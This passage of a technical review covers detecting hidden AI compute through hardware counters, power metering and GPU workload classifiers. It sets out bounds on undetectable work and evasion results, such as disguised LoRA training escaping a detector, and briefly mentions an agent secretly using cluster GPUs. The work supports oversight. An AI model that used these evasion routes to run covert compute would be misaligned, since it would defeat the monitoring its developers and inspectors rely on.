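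The experiment's results may be too pessimistic because Zhou and colleagues cut the malware off from the internet but left the harmless programs connected. They say that both kinds of program worked properly, but malware that cannot reach its controller may do less than usual and so be harder to detect.

### Small jobs inside large programs

Zhou and colleagues also built ransomware into the text editor Notepad++. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Theirs encrypted one picture every five seconds while the editor ran. Five of the six classifiers failed to detect it. Only 51% of the sixth classifier's alarms were correct, about what guessing would achieve if half the test runs were infected.

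The ransomware went undetected because it contributed only a small part of the events counted. The researchers added up the events in each recording over 32 intervals of about two seconds. Encrypting one picture probably takes a small fraction of that time, and the editor's activity varies between intervals by more than the encryption adds. A classifier has to tolerate this variation to avoid raising an alarm at every ordinary change in the editor's behaviour.

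The same would apply to a small fine-tuning job on a server that handles a heavy and irregular stream of requests. A large training run is much harder to hide, because the permitted work would have to be even larger. A shorter measurement window would make a brief burst a larger share of the total, but would also create more opportunities for false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues raise the more basic objection that hardware counters can't show whether a program is malicious. Ransomware and a privacy tool may both encrypt files with the same library, and their counts will look the same. They differ in who holds the key, which the counters don't measure. Cryptomining is a partial exception, since few people mine by accident and an owner can ban it. Training is also an exception on a cluster that is only supposed to run inference, but not on a developer's research cluster.

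### Why the counts vary

Hardware performance counters can give different totals for identical runs. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, found this even under strictly controlled conditions and for counts that should be exact, such as the number of completed instructions.

In *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (2019), Das, Werner and colleagues investigated the causes of counter errors by running short programs whose instruction counts they could work out by hand. Some errors came from interruptions by the operating system. When a program touches memory that the system has not yet set up for it, the processor pauses to handle the "page fault", and the counter adds an extra instruction. The number of page faults depends partly on what else the computer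 is doing. Other errors came from the way the processor counts. For example, the counter recorded only 253 instructions for a program that carried out a million repeated memory writes.

Reading the counters can also distort them. Many tools interrupt the processor after a set number of events to take a reading, and each interruption adds to the count. Das and colleagues tested a published detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's existing code. The detector caught 19% of the attack windows at its original setting, but none when they took readings six times as often.

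Some detectors also made errors because they mixed up data from different programs. A counter belongs to a processor core and counts events from every program that runs on it. The operating system switches between programs many times a second, so the monitor has to save the counts at every switch, which several published detectors did not do. One malware sample went through 11,735 switches in a minute, and Das and colleagues estimated that about 15% of its data was contaminated or incomplete. They wrote a tool that saved the counts correctly and compared it with the common method on 313 malware samples. With the tool, the average score rose from 87% to 89% for separating malware from harmless programs. For identifying the malware family, it rose by about 8 points overall and by 32 points for one family.

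An attacker can also inflate the counts on purpose, and Das and colleagues showed that this defeats the return-oriented programming detector. They reviewed 41 security papers that used performance counters. All 41 recommended the counters, four acknowledged that the counts vary between runs, and none corrected for the variation. They concluded that counters are too fragile to be the only source of data for detecting malware.

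These faults do not affect the power and utilisation readings that GPU monitors mostly use, though sampling gaps in NVIDIA's power readings cause other errors. The mixing problem still applies, because when two jobs share a GPU, its power sensor measures only their combined draw, and no software can save a separate reading for each.

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) repeated their criticism of the method in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters and Machine Learning*, but added that many researchers had since avoided the shortcomings and improved their methods. Designers of the 2026 GPU classifiers followed some of the critics' advice by testing the classifiers on AI models and disguises left out of training.

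### Recognising supercomputer jobs from power

The closest precedent for monitoring an AI data centre comes from supercomputing. Supercomputer centres give researchers large amounts of processor time for approved projects, and some users are tempted to mine cryptocurrency with it. Berkeley Lab holds a patent on identifying jobs from fine-grained power measurements. The lab had earlier tried recording the messages that parts of a program send to one another, but this slowed the machines so much that nobody used it.

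In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) used the power draw of whole racks of Intel servers to look for unwanted jobs such as mining. They trained a random forest on known legitimate jobs, and it reached a precision of up to 97% and a detection rate of 95%.

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues adapted the method to a single IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021). They wanted to help a scheduler save energy, not to detect misuse. The server's built-in power readings were too coarse, so they attached meters to its power supplies and took 200 readings a second. They ran six standard scientific benchmarks, including a Fourier transform and a sorting program, for about five minutes each. The classifier labeled each stretch of a new recording by its closest match in the training data. Its average F1 score was 98%.

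The score fell to 85% in a second experiment, which used a different version of the benchmarks and varied the number of parallel processes. Accuracy recovered when each benchmark had a separate label for each number of processes. The classifier had apparently learned more about how a program looks in a particular configuration than about the program itself. An AI model would pose a similar problem, because its power draw changes with the number of requests it handles at once and with the software that serves it.

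Köhler and colleagues tested only on new runs of programs that were in the training data. This is reasonable for a job scheduler, since the same programs run every week, but less suitable for finding misuse. A classifier that always picks the closest match would give an unknown program one of the six known labels. A monitor would also need a rule for deciding when the closest match is too far away, and that rule would have its own error rate.

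Both groups assumed that one job runs at a time, which is common on supercomputers and on many AI training clusters. Köhler and colleagues also kept other processes to a minimum, and left background noise and simultaneous jobs for later work. The results are good evidence that different computations have recognisable power signatures on a machine running little else, but much weaker evidence that a monitor could identify a misused server in a busy data centre.

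### What a false-alarm rate means for a large cluster

Suppose a detector scores each of 10,000 GPUs every 30 seconds, which comes to 28.8 million scores a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 288,000 false flags a day. If one GPU runs covert training all day and the detector flags 99% of its 30-second windows, that adds about 2,850 correct flags. About 99 of every 100 flags are then false, even though the detector classifies 99% of windows correctly for both covert training and legitimate work.

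Waiting for repeated flags greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag does not make the next more likely. The chance of three false flags in a row on a GPU doing permitted work is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The table shows how often permitted work would meet each rule across the 10,000 GPUs. It also shows the chance of catching covert work within a single stretch of the required length if the detector flags 90% of covert windows.

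| Rule for raising an alarm | Times a day that permitted work meets the rule | Chance of catching covert work in one stretch |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 288,000 | 90% |
| Three flags in any five windows | 284 | 99% |
| Three flags in a row | 29 | 73% |
| Four flags in a row | 0.3 | 66% |

The lower chances in the last two rows matter less for a job that lasts for hours, because the monitor has many stretches in which to catch it. If a disguise cut the detection rate to 20% per window, an hour of covert work would still produce three flags in a row about half the time. Jobs that last only a minute or two could escape detection.

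In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably still resemble it half a minute later. Suppose that 1% of permitted windows are flagged, as before, but that a false flag is followed by another 80% of the time. The chance of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%. Permitted work would meet the rule about 184,000 times a day, in some 37,000 separate episodes, compared with 29 times a day if the errors were independent.

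In the extreme case, 1% of the GPUs run a permitted job that the detector always misclassifies as training. It flags those 100 GPUs in every window, so repeating the test never clears them. Staff could check the job once and exempt it, but someone who knew about the exemption could make covert work look like that job. A software update that changes how a popular model uses the hardware may also make thousands of GPUs look suspicious at once.

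A second source of evidence with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than another flag from the same detector. For example, a developer could clear most of the permitted jobs by checking flagged GPUs against the scheduler accounts, which a misleading power pattern does not affect.

### Tests that a detector should pass

The malware studies suggest five tests for any detector of covert AI work:

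- Unseen programs. All recordings of a program belong either in training or in testing. The same should apply to close relatives, such as several sizes of one AI model. Researchers should repeat the split many times and report the spread of the results.
- Unseen hardware. A detector trained on some GPUs should work on other cards of the same model, since their power readings can differ by several per cent. If its designers claim that it works on other models too, they should test it on one that was absent from training.
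- Unseen disguises. Someone who did not build the detector should try to evade it, with time to adapt and a stated budget for lost speed. The results for new disguises should stand apart from those for familiar ones.
- Realistic background load. The test should include the mix of permitted jobs that the cluster really runs, with several jobs sharing a machine if that is normal there. It should also include small covert jobs beside large permitted ones.
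- A stated false-alarm rate. Designers should give the rate per window and the number of alarms per day for a cluster of a given size, and say which permitted jobs cause them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a detector has to get through about three million independent permitted windows without a false alarm. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs produces that many 30-second windows in two and a half hours, but they are far from independent, so the test should run for weeks and cover many kinds of work.

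## Estimating how much hidden computation a power reading allows

The detectors in malware and supercomputing research are designed to recognise what kind of program is running. An inspector enforcing a limit on training compute also needs to know how many operations the machines performed, and whether the declared jobs account for all of them. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Nearly all the research on this assumes that a company or a state is hiding work from an outside inspector.

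### Counting chips, hours and tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

The hardware method uses utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. The token method multiplies the number of tokens by the operations per token (about six per active parameter in training and two in inference). An inspector can compare the two results because the hardware figure covers everything the chips did, while the token figure covers only the declared work. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, suggests that a large gap between them could indicate undercounting.

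The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough data on one day of its inference service in February 2025 to try the comparison. The service ran on an average of 1,814 H800 GPUs. It read 266 billion tokens that were not already in its cache and generated another 168 billion, a total of 434 billion. DeepSeek's V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

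- Declared work: 434 billion tokens × 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations = 3.2 × 10²² operations
- Capacity: 1,814 GPUs × 86,400 seconds × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 3.1 × 10²³ operations

The peak speed is for 8-bit numbers, which the service used for its matrix multiplications. The declared work uses about 10.4% of capacity, or somewhat more if attention is included.

Suppose a company with the same service also ran secret jobs worth 5% of the declared work, or 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. That is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 38 billion tokens. The true utilisation would be 10.9% instead of 10.4%. An inspector could notice the difference only by knowing in advance, to within half a percentage point, what utilisation this kind of service achieves without secret jobs. If the inspector's best estimate were 8–13%, the range of possible total computation would be nearly ten times as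 large as the secret work.

In practice the uncertainty can be much larger. Baker and colleagues put the utilisation of AI chips at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. For language-model training, the Joint Research Centre gives a range of 20–60%. Its hardware-based and token-based estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts a 30% error margin in estimates. On a run of 10²⁵ operations, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the Commission's estimate for a one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 GPU hours to train. A 30% margin is reasonable for deciding whether a regulation applies to a developer, but it is far too large for finding hidden work.

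An inspector cannot work out how fast a chip was computing from the "GPU utilisation" figure that monitoring tools display, because that figure is the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports both utilisation and the share of peak speed achieved during training. With the smallest batches, utilisation on NVIDIA GPUs was 40–55%, while the jobs achieved about 1% of peak speed. On an AMD GPU, utilisation was 100% for every job.

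Baker and colleagues describe some ways to do the accounting despite this. An inspector could assume that the declared work ran about as efficiently as possible and treat the remaining chip-hours as unexplained. Electricity meters on the servers would be enough to count the hours. Assuming a high utilisation leaves little room for hidden work, but it also puts honest operators with slower software under suspicion. If the inspector assumed 20% utilisation, DeepSeek's declared tokens would account for only about half of its GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could give less efficient operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

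Alternatively, the inspector could estimate the executed operations from power draw and compare them with the declared ones. Recomputation complicates this for training. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the executed operations from 6 to 8 per parameter and token, a third more than the model requires. The European Commission excludes recomputation from its count, but it still uses energy, so an operator could pass off hidden work as recomputation. Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of executed to required operations. The comparison is simpler for inference, which involves no recomputation by default.

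Another option is to compare each chip's power pattern with the one expected from its declared job, which depends on how well classifiers can recognise types of work.

### From watts to operations

Someone who knows what a GPU is running can predict its power draw fairly well. Enskat and Wiesner measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU to make such predictions for data-centre simulators. Power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation, meaning the share of the GPU's peak speed achieved, not the utilisation figure that monitoring tools report. With one line for each GPU type, the average error was 3.5–14% depending on the type, and 11% for the A100. With a separate line for each number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, no more than the variation between repeats of the same run.

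Errors matter more to an inspector, who has to estimate utilisation from power rather than power from utilisation. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. An 11% error at 300 watts is 33 watts, or about seven points of utilisation. Average utilisation across the six GPU types was only 28–44% at the largest batch size, so seven points is a sizeable share of the work. The inspector could reduce the error by using the number format and batch size, but would have to take both from the operator's declaration or check them some other way.

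The straight line also failed for the smallest batches. Utilisation fell below 1.3%, but the GPUs still drew about 60% as much power as with the largest batches, since they spent most of their time moving data from memory. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of small devices running vision-language models, likewise calls operation counts a poor proxy for energy when decoding dominates. High power draw is therefore weak evidence that GPUs are doing a lot of arithmetic, and an operator could falsely claim that energy used for something else went to memory-heavy work.

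*Wattchmen* (2026) estimates the energy of individual GPU instructions after subtracting the energy the GPU uses when idle. It uses a count of the instructions that ran, which an inspector does not have if the operator is uncooperative. Baker and colleagues expect that a power reading might reveal only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

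Such a menu leaves room for cheating even if each claim is plausible. Suppose one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run the 200-unit option on both servers but claim the 100-unit option for each, hiding half of the work. Baker and colleagues would therefore accept a combination of claims only if it describes an efficient use of the machines.

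### Why one power reading fits many workloads

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the November 2026 study by Kimpson and colleagues, asks how much work an operator could hide if it did everything possible to mislead the inspector. The study starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts and F is the number of operations per second. r is the energy per operation, measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. P₀ is the overhead power, which the machine draws whether or not it computes, because of leakage currents, cooling and idle circuits.

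The value of r depends on what the chip is doing, so an inspector can't calculate the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a constant. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors, and four things affect how much switching an operation needs or how much energy each switch uses.

| Factor | Effect on energy per operation | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
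| Number format | A 32-bit multiplication involves more circuitry than an 8-bit one | 13.5 |
| Data values | Energy goes into changing bits, and a stream of zeros changes hardly any | 1.88 |
| Memory locality | Data from distant memory passes through more circuits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |

Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three on an A100. They ran one matrix multiplication in 60 variants, combining five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of almost 25. Locality made little difference because a matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The researchers expect locality to matter more for memory-bound programs. They could not control the GPU's clock, so the figure for voltage comes from device physics.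 Clock speed cancels out of the energy per operation, but a faster clock generally requires a higher voltage.

One reading therefore fits many different workloads. If a GPU uses 1,000 joules on top of its overhead, it may have done 5 × 10¹⁴ operations at 2 pJ each or 2 × 10¹⁵ at 0.5 pJ. The overhead is uncertain too. An inspector cannot just subtract an idle machine's reading, because the operator controls the fans, clocks and idle states and could make the overhead lower than the inspector assumed. A longer recording would average out random meter noise but not remove this ambiguity.

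### Deriving the bound

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. It also assumes that the declared work ran, and that it used the declared number format. A meter cannot confirm either of these, so the inspector would need a separate check, such as re-running samples of the work or using cryptographic proofs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
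|---|---|---|
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per operation of declared work | 2.19 pJ and 1.10 pJ |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per operation of hidden work | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 W |
| F_max | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's format divided by F_max | 2 |
| h | Declared work as a share of the machine's capacity | The operator chooses |
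| β | Upper limit on hidden work as a share of the same capacity | The result |

Capacity here means F_max multiplied by the length of the observation, so β = 1 corresponds to the number of operations the machine could do in the declared format by running at full speed throughout.

Energy sets one limit. A fair inspector can raise an alarm only if the machine used more energy than honest work could explain, and honest work might have cost r_hi per operation with the overhead at its highest. A cheating operator runs the declared work at r_lo with the overhead at its lowest. The difference is energy that the operator can spend on hidden work at r_cov per operation. Expressed as a share of capacity, the hidden work can be at most

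sh + b, where s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov and b = ΔP₀ / (r_cov × F_max)

The term sh grows with the amount of declared work, because more declared work can hide more undeclared computation. The term b comes from the overhead alone and is the same for any h.

Time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the observation, so hidden work has at most the remaining 1 − h. It may run in a faster format than the declared work, which gives a cap of

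γ(1 − h)

This cap shrinks as declared work grows. At h = 1 the machine is full and nothing can be hidden, however ambiguous the energy is. Near h = 0 there is plenty of free time but not much cover. The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two, and it is largest where they are equal. Setting sh + b = γ(1 − h) gives h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), and putting this back into either limit gives the worst case:

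β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

The formula holds as long as b is smaller than γ. If the overhead alone leaves more energy than the machine can use in its free time, the worst case is γ.

### The result for an A100

The declared range of 1.10–2.19 pJ comes from the 16-bit variants of the matrix multiplication. For the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of the card in different idle states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, from a cold card, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. Allowing 5% either way for meter error widened the range between them to 41.2 watts.

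Dividing a machine's total energy by its total operations overstates the energy needed for hidden work, because the result includes overhead that a machine already switched on would use anyway. The researchers therefore added measured amounts of work within a fixed ten-second observation and recorded how much the total energy rose. Each extra 8-bit operation took about 0.53 pJ. They assumed 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the confidence interval, because less energy per operation would let a cheater hide more work in the same amount of energy. An A100's published peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers, which gives γ = 2.

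With these values:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26 (the "pico" in picojoules and the "trillion" in the speed cancel)
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity. An inspector who has a perfect power meter and has checked the number format then cannot rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format, or nearly three times the declared work.

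This overstates the danger in some respects. The extra operations in the measurement were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing. Hidden training would also probably use 16-bit numbers, since Kimpson and colleagues do not consider 8-bit integers viable for training a frontier model. If the inspector can assume 16-bit hidden work, r_cov rises to 0.76 pJ, γ falls to 1 and β* comes to 0.66. Using the published peak speeds also favors the cheater. With the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, the 8-bit figure would be 0.91.

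The formula also allows the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work to all use their minimum energy at once, and nobody has shown that this is possible on one machine. To find out how much of the ambiguity can be exploited in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that did the same declared work and used closely matched amounts of energy, but one job in each pair also did hidden work. All the cheating runs passed the energy test, and the largest hid work worth 0.41 of the card's capacity. The worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

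The lower figure is reliable as a count of operations but less convincing as a measure of useful hidden computation, because each hidden operation used only 0.54 pJ, about as much as multiplying zeros. Operations from a real language model used about 2.5 pJ each in a later measurement, so the same energy would have supported such operations at roughly 0.09 of the card's capacity.

### What would bring the bound down

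The formula has only a few inputs, so an inspector can lower β* only by narrowing the range of energy per operation for declared work, raising the minimum energy per operation for hidden work, narrowing the overhead band or ruling out faster number formats. Kimpson and colleagues analyze a series of such restrictions, adding each to the previous ones.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Change in the inputs | β* | Can an inspector meet the condition today? |
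|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | None | 1.16 | Only with a separate check of the declared work |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the operator's clock speed | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | No |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a measured language-model layer | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the operator |
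| The card's overhead is that of a card with a job loaded | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | It is an assumption, though a reasonable one |

Even the first line depends on confirming the number format, which many proposals treat as a separate project. If the inspector could not confirm it, the declared work might have used anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, and the energy limit would hardly restrict the operator.

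By re-running the declared work on the same data, the inspector can measure its energy use instead of allowing for a wide range of possible values. The operator can then no longer attribute high energy use to its data. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the inspector's hardware and the operator's. Measured energy use agreed to within 2–3% across three more A100s of the same type, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ on that basis. Nobody has measured the gap for other GPU models, firmware or cooling systems. If the gap were 0.2 pJ, their guess for hardware from another manufacturer, β* would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

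Re-running the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Otherwise, the work might have run at a different voltage, and the inspector must again allow for a factor of about 1.5 in its energy use. The bound then stays at around 1, hardly better than with the meter and the format check alone. A chip could report its clock speed in signed form, the facility could lock its clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock frequency from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is deployable yet.

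The inspector would also need a data centre in which to re-run the work. The operator's models and data may be secret, so both sides would have to trust that data centre, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on a different kind of condition, one the inspector cannot check. It assumes that an operator hides work to get something useful from it, and that useful operations take more energy than multiplying zeros. To measure that energy, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. In the two configurations they tested, an operation used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ, about five times the energy of multiplying zeros. The energy was higher because real data change more bits and part of the layer still ran in 16-bit format.

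This assumption seems sound, since nobody gains from hidden zeros. The figure of 2.53 pJ is less secure, because it comes from two versions of one layer of a fairly small model, and an operator with much to gain would look for a way to do useful work with less energy. Kimpson and colleagues say that it is not a universal minimum. Still, it may be more useful to an inspector today than re-running the work. If 2.53 pJ is the only change to the first line of the table, the formula gives a β* of about 0.40, without the need for a trusted data centre. The actual value would be higher if the operator varied its clock speed, and the same applies to the 1.16.

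The last restriction narrows the overhead band. The widest band includes the power draw of a cold card with nothing loaded, but a card that runs declared work for part of the observation and hidden work for the rest is never in that state. Excluding the cold-card readings lowers β* to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for most of the remaining β*, and a trusted on-site measurement of overhead would lower β* to about 0.030.

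β measures hidden work as a fraction of peak capacity, but training runs often achieve only around 40% of peak speed. An undetectable β of 0.059 therefore equals about 15% of what the same card would deliver in an ordinary training run.

Suppose each card in a hall of 10,000 A100s could hide the same share of its capacity. The hidden operations would reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110, in roughly 320 days at 1.16, three years at 0.34 and 17 years at 0.059. Newer GPUs are several times faster, which would shorten all three periods. Power metering would be a real obstacle to hidden training on that scale if the conditions behind the lowest figure could be met, but not if the only safeguards were a meter and a format check.

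### From one card to a data centre

These figures all come from measurements of A100s in a single cluster with one driver version. The formula applies to any chip, but these values of β* do not hold for newer GPUs, because they have different number formats, peak speeds and idle power.

Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the GPU's own NVML counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was tampering with the card. An inspector would use a meter on the supply cable, which also records losses in power conversion and possibly the power used for cooling. Both would widen the overhead band and raise the bound. The GPU's clock also stayed within about 3% of one speed while the researchers measured the energy used by declared work, whereas a real operator could vary it freely. A wider range of clock speeds would widen the range of these energy measurements and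 might also reduce the energy needed for hidden work, so 1.16 may be too low for an operator who exploits this.

No version of the bound exists for a whole facility, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for many devices as an open question. Multiplying the result for one card by the number of cards, as in the calculation for 10,000 GPUs, ignores that the operator can choose how to spread the declared work. The amount that one card can hide depends heavily on h, from almost nothing on a full card to a maximum when h is 42%. An operator could keep some cards full and others partly loaded, or use different number formats on different cards. Shared cooling and power supplies also add overhead that doesn't belong to any one card.

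A developer watching its own agents can read or lock the clocks, knows which number formats its jobs use, and can re-run a suspicious job on the same type of hardware without asking anyone's permission. So a developer can routinely meet the condition that no inspector can meet today, provided that no agent has gained the administrator rights to change the clocks or falsify the readings. But an agent that used one GPU in a thousand for an afternoon would stay far below even the lowest bound on hidden computation for the whole cluster, so the developer would have to account for each GPU's energy separately.

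This estimate uses only the total energy over a period. In the model, the timing of the power draw adds no information, because the operator can freely vary the energy per operation and the overhead from moment to moment. But real chips take time to change their clock speed and power draw, and they cannot exceed their peak speed. An inspector who modelled these constraints could probably rule out some of the hidden workloads that are consistent with the total energy. Changes in power draw can also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing, since training steps, for example, can produce a regular pattern.

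## Telling training from inference on individual GPUs

Training repeats a cycle that inference lacks, and two 2026 studies tried to recognise it on individual GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari used on-chip counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on the supply cable. In both studies, the evader is a human customer or operator.

### How training loads a GPU

The forward and backward passes of training load the chip in much the same way, since both are mostly large matrix multiplications. The GPU has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. It also stores gradients and optimiser state, so training takes far more memory than the model's weights alone.

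During training, a GPU's current drops briefly once per step because its arithmetic units are idle for most of the optimiser update, while data moves to and from memory. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the GPU has to read and rewrite all of them while doing only a few operations on each. Suppose an H200 trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens per step. The forward and backward passes need 6 × 8 billion × 4,096, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take half a second at 400 trillion operations per second. If the update moves 28 bytes per parameter, it moves 224 gigabytes in total, which takes about 47 milliseconds at the card's memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second. With LoRA, the update covers only the small set of added weights, so the drop is much shorter.

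Training on several GPUs also creates traffic between them. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data, and the GPUs combine their gradients once per step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Power falls while the GPUs wait for one another, by about 30% in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. A GPU training alone has no gradients to exchange, so it does not show this drop.

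Inference can also run on several GPUs, but its traffic differs from that of training. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of both training and inference. When GPUs split each layer of a model between them, they must exchange results twice per layer for every token they generate. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that means 64 exchanges per token, each of only about 8 kilobytes per answer in progress.

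A single measure of load does not separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. They ran 286 non-training configurations of image and language models on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. The arithmetic intensity of prefill was very close to that of training, while that of decode was far from it because decode is limited by memory.

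Counting the operations the chip executes has a similar weakness, because a GPU's matrix units process blocks of fixed size and fill any unused part with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating text in small batches executed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. A detector therefore has to track how the load changes over time.

### Nine counters read once a second

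Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The workloads included AI training, inference, scientific computing, cryptomining and graphics rendering. They polled nine NVML counters about once a second and cut the recordings into 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds.

For each window, they calculated 166 features, such as the average and spread of each counter, the growth in memory use, and how closely the power draw matched its value a few seconds earlier. A random forest then classified the window by combining the votes of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features.

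The version intended for deployment works in two stages. The first uses all the features to detect whether the GPU is doing AI work. If it is, the second classifies the work as training or inference, relying on how the readings change over time. The second stage leaves out absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that the forest doesn't just learn how much power a particular card or model uses.

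Across the whole set of recordings, the forest was 98.2% accurate with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. All windows from one run stayed together in either training or testing, but other runs of the same program could be in the training data. The researchers also ran two harder tests:

- When they held back one kind of ordinary workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%.
- When they held back one GPU model at a time, accuracy on ordinary workloads was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the B200.

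A classifier trained on only one GPU model transferred less well, especially from consumer cards to data-centre cards. Window length made little difference, and accuracy was about 98% even with five seconds of data. Logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each feature, reached only 89.8%, so much of the useful information seems to lie in combinations of features.

### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

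Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguise strategies and retraining the detector on them, testing 20 families of strategies in five rounds. After retraining, the detector caught every run that used a strategy from its training data. The last column below shows how well it did when the tested strategy was left out of that data.

| Round | Type of disguise | Caught by the detector from before the round | Caught after retraining, strategy unseen |
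|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

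The detection rate for unseen strategies averaged 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two families from the fifth round included. The 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp give for this average is the accuracy on the whole set of recordings.

The averages are also a poor guide to how often an evader would be caught, because an evader would choose the strategy that works best. In the first round, the detector caught only 59% of training that kept the GPU lightly loaded. The final detector might catch more, since the researchers tested each strategy with a version trained only on disguises from that round and earlier ones.

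In the fifth and hardest round, the evader could examine the detector from round four, and the best tactics escaped that detector 94% of the time. After retraining on the other fifth-round strategies, the detector caught 87% of disguised full fine-tuning but only 43% of disguised LoRA. The LoRA figure comes from just three variants of one technique.

Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But it might be normal under an agreement between states. Each side would probably want to inspect the other's detector before allowing it into its data centres, so an evader would know how the detector works. The 43–87% range would then be more relevant than the 95% figure.

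Training across several GPUs was much harder to hide. On servers with eight A100s, H200s or B200s, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training, even when it had not seen the disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which gives the evader another pattern to disguise. The result matters for large training runs, which cannot fit on one GPU. But the multi-GPU evader had no knowledge of the detector, and the researchers tested nothing larger than a single server.

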